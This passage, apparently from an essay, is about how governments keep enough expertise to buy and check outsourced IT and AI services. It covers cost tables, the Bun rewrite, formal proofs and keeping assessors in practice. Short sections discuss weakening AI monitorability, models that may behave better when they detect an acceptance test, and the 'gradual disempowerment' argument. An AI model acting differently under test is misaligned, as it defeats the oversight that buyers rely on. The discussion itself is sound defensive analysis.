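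A supplier quoted the agency £26 million for two services. The agency's own staff then built both, plus two more, for less than £5 million. An agency without engineers might have negotiated the £26 million down to £22 million and considered that a success. However, this is only one agency, and it was also changing how it worked in other ways.

### Where outsourcing has worked

The Institute for Government's *Government outsourcing* (2019) also makes a strong case against insourcing everything. It concluded that contracting out waste collection, cleaning, catering and maintenance had brought significant savings, and that bringing them all back in-house could make them worse and more expensive. Sasse and colleagues put the early savings at up to 20% of operating costs in some cases, though suppliers achieved part of this by cutting workers' pay and conditions. The 2019 report drew on more than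 50 interviews with officials, suppliers and others (Eichler, 2019, *Think tank reveals outsourcing’s ‘mixed’ record*).

A buyer can judge most of these services without specialists. If a company stops emptying the bins, residents will call the council within days. The successes suggest that governments do not need deep expertise in everything they buy, but are weak evidence about buying a safety case or an accounting system, whose faults can stay hidden for years.

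Outsourcing has sometimes saved money in IT, even though IT is not a simple service. *How to approach insourcing and outsourcing* (Lilly, Haddon and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the British government first contracted out its IT, suppliers knew much more about the subject than officials did, and some public bodies made significant savings. ITPro's *Public sector IT outsourcing labelled a success despite repeated failures* reports that National Savings and Investments, a state-owned savings bank, saved £176 million through a contract it signed in 1999. But the same article cites a survey in which IT outsourcing generally raised public bodies' spending by 8.6%.

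The think tank also found no evidence for politicians' claims that outsourcing can still save 20% to 30%, and said that outsourcing probation, the supervision of offenders in the community, had failed on every measure. Lilly and colleagues explain that companies now have less of an advantage because public bodies became more efficient once they had to compete with them. If that is right, a government that stopped outsourcing altogether might slowly lose some of those efficiency gains.

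In-house teams fail too, as the Post Office's did when it tried to replace Horizon. An in-house team can also become a kind of monopoly supplier. Its managers may not see rivals' prices, and they have as much reason as any contractor to describe a late project as nearly finished. Sasse and colleagues recommend that public bodies stay able to switch between in-house work and outsourcing "without being captured by either approach". To do this, public bodies would need people who can judge both their own engineers and a contractor's.

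### Can competition replace expertise?

A sceptic might say that a government with several good bidders needs few experts, because rivals will keep the price down and expose one another's weaknesses. There is decent evidence that more bidders mean lower prices. Each extra bidder for an American highway project is associated with costs about 8% lower. Lilly and colleagues give a smaller average reduction of 2.5% per extra bidder for government contracts. Liscow and colleagues also cite a study of medicine purchases in Chile, in which one more bidder cut costs by about 10%.

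Finding another bidder is usually quicker than training an engineer. The California study also found that an engineer's quality mattered most where competition was weak, which suggests that strong competition can partly substitute for a good engineer. The Pentagon's quick move away from Claude supports the sceptic's view too, since several companies were eager to take Anthropic's place.

But competition depends on staff to write good plans and find bidders. Contractors told Liscow and colleagues that poor plans raise costs. States that more often sought out new bidders paid less, but about 70% of states rarely looked for any. A third of the projects in Liscow's American data had two bidders or fewer. In Britain, 23% of public contracts awarded in 2018 had only one bidder, up from 15% two years earlier, though part of the rise came from an increase in small contracts.

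Competition also helps a buyer mainly before the contract is signed. Liscow and colleagues cite research on US defence contracts in which wider publicity attracted more bidders and lower bids, but the work then ran later and further over budget. A buyer still has to check that it received what it paid for. More bidders for Horizon in 1996 could not have helped the Post Office tell in 2005 whether a branch's shortfall came from theft or a software error.

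### When do specialists pay for themselves?

An example with invented numbers shows how much a team of experts would have to save to cover its own cost. Suppose a government spends £800 million a year on a large IT contract and employs 200 specialists to specify and check the work. Each specialist costs £100,000 a year, including pension and other expenses, so the team costs £20 million. It pays for itself if it cuts the cost of the contract by 2.5%.

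The saving needed is the team's cost divided by the contract's cost. This table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Team's cost per year | Saving needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 specialists at £100,000, contract of £800 million a year | £20 million | 2.5% |
| Each specialist costs £150,000 | £30 million | 3.75% |
| 100 specialists are enough | £10 million | 1.25% |
| The contract is worth only £200 million a year | £20 million | 10% |
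| The team can influence only a quarter of the £800 million | £20 million | 10% of that quarter |
| The team achieves nothing in the first three years of a ten-year contract | £20 million | About 3.6% in each of the other seven |

The tax authority's contract with Capgemini was nearly this large, and the suppliers' profits exceeded the original target by an amount equal to about 3.7% of what the authority paid them. More specialists might not have prevented this, but given the size of the excess, a saving of 2.5% seems plausible.

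The highway studies point to larger savings, though road building is very different from software. Liscow and colleagues estimate that a project head who is one standard deviation better saves California about $749,000 a year, or $475,000 on a more cautious assumption. The average project head costs the state $154,000 in pay and benefits, and senior engineers in private firms earn roughly $210,000 to $380,000. California could therefore match private pay for its best engineers and still save money. However, the estimated savings are averages, and expensive projects raise them. On a project of median cost, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of quality saves $384,000, and a typical project head handles about one project every two years.

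This calculation leaves out disasters. Suppose the contract has some chance each year of a failure costing £2 billion, and the specialists reduce that chance by one percentage point. On average they prevent £20 million of losses a year, which covers their whole cost even if they never lower a price. Nobody can reliably measure such a small change in risk, so a finance ministry may reasonably be unimpressed. But the £2 billion figure is not absurd, since victims of the Horizon scandal had received about £1.6 billion by June 2026.

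All of this assumes that managers act on what the specialists tell them. If they don't, the team costs £20 million a year and saves nothing.

Specialist staff are also much harder for small buyers to justify. A council with a £5 million contract would need to save 10% to cover the cost of just five specialists, and five people may be too few to cover software, security and data. The council would probably do better to share a team with other councils, as long as it keeps at least one person of its own who knows what to ask that team.

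## Whether AI makes a buyer's expertise easier to keep or easier to lose

AI can now do some of the technical work that governments have long paid contractors to do, and it can help check what contractors deliver. A small government team could use it to do far more of its own work. But a government could also buy AI as a service and let the people who understood the work leave, as several governments did with earlier kinds of outsourcing.

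### Rebuilding a large system with a small team

The Post Office spent about three years trying and failing to replace Horizon. The British tax authority still pays Fujitsu to host a system that runs on software from the 1970s. Some rewrites of large systems have since become much faster and cheaper.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

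Sumner had advantages that a government department might lack. He had written the first version of Bun himself, and he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and few officials could do that kind of work.

Bun also had about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million checks, that worked whatever language Bun was written in. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days, but none of it compiled. Much of the remaining time was spent getting the new code to run and pass the tests. Without the tests, Sumner would have had no good way to tell whether the million lines of new code worked.

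The tests still missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. The translation also copied at least one error from the original, so a faithful translation of Horizon would probably have kept many of its bugs.

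*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (Vaughan, 2026) calls the project a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. Vaughan points to more than 13,000 "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's usual protections against memory errors don't fully apply. Sumner replies that these blocks contain only about 4% of the code, that most are a single line, and that he expects their number to fall.

A government could create similar tests for an old system from its own records. The tax authority, for example, could run last year's returns through the old and new software and investigate every difference. It would need the right to use the code, and people who understood tax well enough to tell which answer was correct. AI therefore makes it much easier to replace a supplier if the buyer can already specify and judge the work, but helps much less if the buyer can't.

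### Accepting code on a proof

A buyer might not need to trust a supplier's programmers if the supplier could prove that the code works. In formal verification, an engineer states a property that a program should have, such as never crashing, and writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks every step.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing these proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. Such proofs appeal to buyers because their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them. When the Coast Guard's contractor certified that its antennas could survive bad weather, the certificate was only as reliable as the contractor.

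Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts years to write. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

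The proofs cover only part of what these libraries do. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, from 239 specified starting points for testing the libraries and with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They also assume simplified models of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most office computers and servers.

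The limit on chips is already weakening. A week later, the security firms Zellic and V12 published a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026) believes the proof is the first of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

A harder problem is software that runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes "logic bugs", in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. Even if Fujitsu had proved that Horizon would never crash, the system could still have shown a subpostmaster a £1,000 shortfall that did not exist.

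The best reply is that a buyer can ask for a proof of something more useful. The Post Office could have required proof that only people in a branch could add transactions to its accounts. Fujitsu could not have proved this, because it was false, and that failure would have exposed the engineers' remote access years before the trial. But someone at the Post Office would have had to think of the requirement and make sure that the proof covered the database as well as the counter software, since an engineer might change the records directly.

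Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point more generally. A proof covers only the model and specification that someone has written, so as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but their argument is sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also very optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Formal proof could therefore spare a buyer much of the work of inspecting code, while making people who can write a good specification even more valuable.

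### Help with specifications and bids

AI can also help write the specification. An official could ask a model to list every way a supplier might satisfy the wording and still deliver something useless. A model given the Coast Guard's vague requirement for video surveillance on its patrol boats would probably spot the missing details about cameras in seconds. It could also compare five long bids against the requirements and list everything each bidder left out or priced separately.

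After the contract is signed, a model could read far more of a supplier's records than any official has time for. It could go through an error log like Fujitsu's every night and match new complaints to known faults, if the contract gave the buyer access to it.

Suppliers can use the same tools, so a weak bidder may submit a convincing document. A buyer can respond by giving less weight to written promises and more to demonstrations, such as the paid studies in which bidders showed the Inland Revenue what they could do.

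A specification that only looks complete is harder to deal with. The Veterans Affairs team that struggled to write criteria for its benefits software would have got a decent first draft from an AI model, but it would still have needed someone who knew how claims go wrong to notice what was missing. Some of the choices in a specification are also political, such as how many people a department may wrongly refuse in order to pay everyone else sooner.

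### Losing practice and losing people

The nuclear inspectors who audited British Energy believed that people who stop doing technical work gradually lose the ability to judge it. AI could make this worse because it often takes over the routine tasks that junior staff learn from. An official who approves 200 AI-written decisions a day also gets little practice at reaching decisions independently.

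AI can also give staff more practice. An engineer who has spent ten years supervising contractors may now be able to build a working tool in a week, and would learn a great deal about where such tools fail, even if a model wrote most of the code. Sumner spent much of his time reading what the agents produced and changing their instructions when he found problems, which is close to the skill a buyer needs. Staff who build things with AI seem likely to keep more of their judgement than staff who only approve its output, though none of this is evidence about how quickly judgement fades when AI does the work.

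Another worry is that the companies that sell AI want to hire the same people who could judge it for a government, and can usually pay them more. AI may partly solve this problem by making each expert more productive. If AI enabled 80 specialists to do the work of 200 who cost £100,000 each, the government could spend £250,000 on each of the 80 for the same total.

A government would have to pay such salaries, and many are unwilling to. A smaller team is also more fragile. If 80 people cover the same number of systems as 200 did, more of them will be the only expert on a system, and each resignation will do more damage.

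### When a model checks a model

When a buyer uses AI to check AI, both may come from the same company. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner had Claude review the code that Claude had written. Each reviewing copy received only the proposed change and instructions to find faults, not the reasoning behind the change.

Checking a model with another copy of itself caught some serious bugs. One piece of code compiled without errors and looked reasonable, but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. This kind of check is therefore much better than none, but the two copies may share blind spots. A government that asked only a supplier's model about that supplier's product would be in a similar position to the Post Office when it asked Fujitsu's engineers about Horizon.

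The buyer can use a rival company's model instead, though it might make some of the same mistakes, especially if both models learned from similar data. The buyer can also test the checker, for example by hiding 50 known faults in a sample of code and counting how many it finds. This doesn't require knowing how the model works, but someone has to invent realistic faults.

Governments and companies also use one model to monitor another while it works, so they can stop it before it does harm. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have been tracking the properties that make this possible, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

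A model might detect an acceptance test and behave better than it would in real use. A buyer can reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of the model's real work after it is finished, so that the model can't behave better only on the cases that will be checked.

### What an outside evaluator can see

A government without enough experts might rely on an independent evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

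METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say which findings depended on redacted evidence.

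A government official who reads the assessment therefore has to trust METR's judgement, because the official cannot check most of the evidence behind it. METR also needed Anthropic's permission to see that evidence, and an evaluator might be tempted to judge a company leniently so that it is invited back.

METR's record suggests that it has resisted this temptation. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review saying that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Deloitte's 2014 review for the Post Office had also reached an unwelcome conclusion, but the Post Office went on denying that remote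 access was possible. The right to publish a disagreement is very valuable, even if some of the evidence stays secret.

A government also has powers that METR lacks. It can pass a law giving its inspectors access, as Britain did for nuclear sites, or refuse to sign a contract that doesn't grant it. It would then need inspectors who understood what they were looking at. It would also have to run other tests, because METR's work on research speed doesn't measure what a benefits office would need to know, such as how often a model misreads a doctor's letter.

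### Changing a model and changing an organisation

The Pentagon's fairly quick move away from Claude is weak evidence about an organisation that has rebuilt itself around AI. After ten years, such an organisation may have stopped training people for the work, redesigned its forms for a model to read, and closed the offices where staff used to do the job.

Switching to another company's model, or having a contractor replace the model in its product, leaves all of this in place. But giving the work back to people gets harder every year that nobody does it by hand.

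*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest version of this worry. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and because officials can resign or refuse an order. If AI takes over these functions one by one, a state may have less reason to act on what its citizens want, and they may have fewer ways to put pressure on it. The paper argues that people could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if no single step looks alarming and no AI seizes power.

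In a reply on the online forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that this would happen if developers could, at little extra cost, make each AI system do what its designers intended. People would then presumably have capable AI working for them, which could warn them that they were losing control and help them prevent it. Greenblatt was more worried that a small group would use AI to take power deliberately.

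This is a strong reply to the claim that people would lose their influence permanently, but it depends on alignment, which developers have not solved, as Taylor and colleagues state plainly. Even if they had, a model that did exactly what its designers wanted might not do what a government department wanted, as the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed.

Even a government that accepts only part of Kulveit's argument can see a problem for itself as a buyer. A department that no longer needs people to do a job will probably not keep them, and will then have nobody to turn to if the AI fails. Governments have long depended on technology, and no tax authority could go back to paper ledgers. But older computer systems mostly left difficult cases to people, who could often tell when the computer was wrong.

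### Who could assess the claims?

Suppose a government department handles 600,000 disability benefit claims a year. The figures are invented. An assessor can decide about 600 claims a year, so the department employs 1,000 assessors. It then buys an AI service that reads each claim with its medical evidence and decides whether to pay. The department keeps 150 assessors for appeals.

The nuclear inspectors would have asked who could do the work if the supplier disappeared. The 150 assessors could decide 90,000 claims a year, or 15% of the total, if they stopped hearing appeals. The backlog would grow by almost 10,000 claims a week, so nearly 130,000 people would be waiting if it took three months to bring in another company's model.

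The inspectors would then have asked when those assessors last did the work. If the assessors now hear only appeals, they never see the claims that the AI wrongly approved or the wrongful refusals that people didn't contest. They might be excellent at appeals but out of practice at deciding ordinary claims.

The department could keep its assessors in practice with fairly little of their time. Each assessor could decide 40 randomly chosen new claims a year without seeing the AI's answer, which would take about 13 working days. Together they would decide 6,000 claims, or 1% of the total. A senior assessor could then review every claim on which the assessor and the AI disagreed, since either might be wrong. This would also give the department its own measure of the AI's accuracy on real claims, so it wouldn't have to rely on the supplier's figures.

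It would not give the department enough people to decide every claim. ONR likewise expects a nuclear licensee only to have enough staff to keep the plant safe until a new contractor arrives. For a benefits office, the equivalent might be to decide the most urgent claims by hand and continue existing payments unchanged. If a tenth of new claims were urgent, 100 assessors could handle them and the other 50 could continue with appeals.

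Assessors alone could not switch the department to another supplier or tell whether the replacement was any good. The table lists what else the department would need to keep and the evidence that would satisfy a sceptical inspector.

| What to keep | Why the department needs it | Evidence of recent practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessors who can decide a new claim | To handle urgent claims if the service stops | Each has decided 40 claims this year without the AI's answer |
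| People who know the benefit rules and can write them as requirements | To specify changes and the next contract | They updated the requirements when the law last changed |
| A private set of past claims with agreed answers | To test any new model or version | Staff used it before accepting the latest version |
| Analysts who can measure errors, including errors that affect some groups more than others | To judge the service without the supplier's figures | They published their own error rate this year |
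| Engineers who can connect the service to a different model | To replace the supplier | They ran a second company's model on real claims, without acting on its answers, in the past six months |
| Copies of the instructions, software and decision records, with the right to reuse them | To give a successor what it needs | Engineers restored a working copy without the supplier's help |
| An official with the authority to suspend the service | To act on what the others find | The official has taken part in a rehearsal of a shutdown |

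A small department could share the analysts and engineers with other departments, but it would need its own assessors and its own experts on the rules.

A manager who had to save money could easily justify cutting the duplicate decisions, because the person and the AI would agree in most cases. Making these decisions would take ten full-time assessors. If an assessor costs £40,000 a year, that is £400,000, or just over 1% of the £34 million the department no longer spends on the 850 assessors who left.
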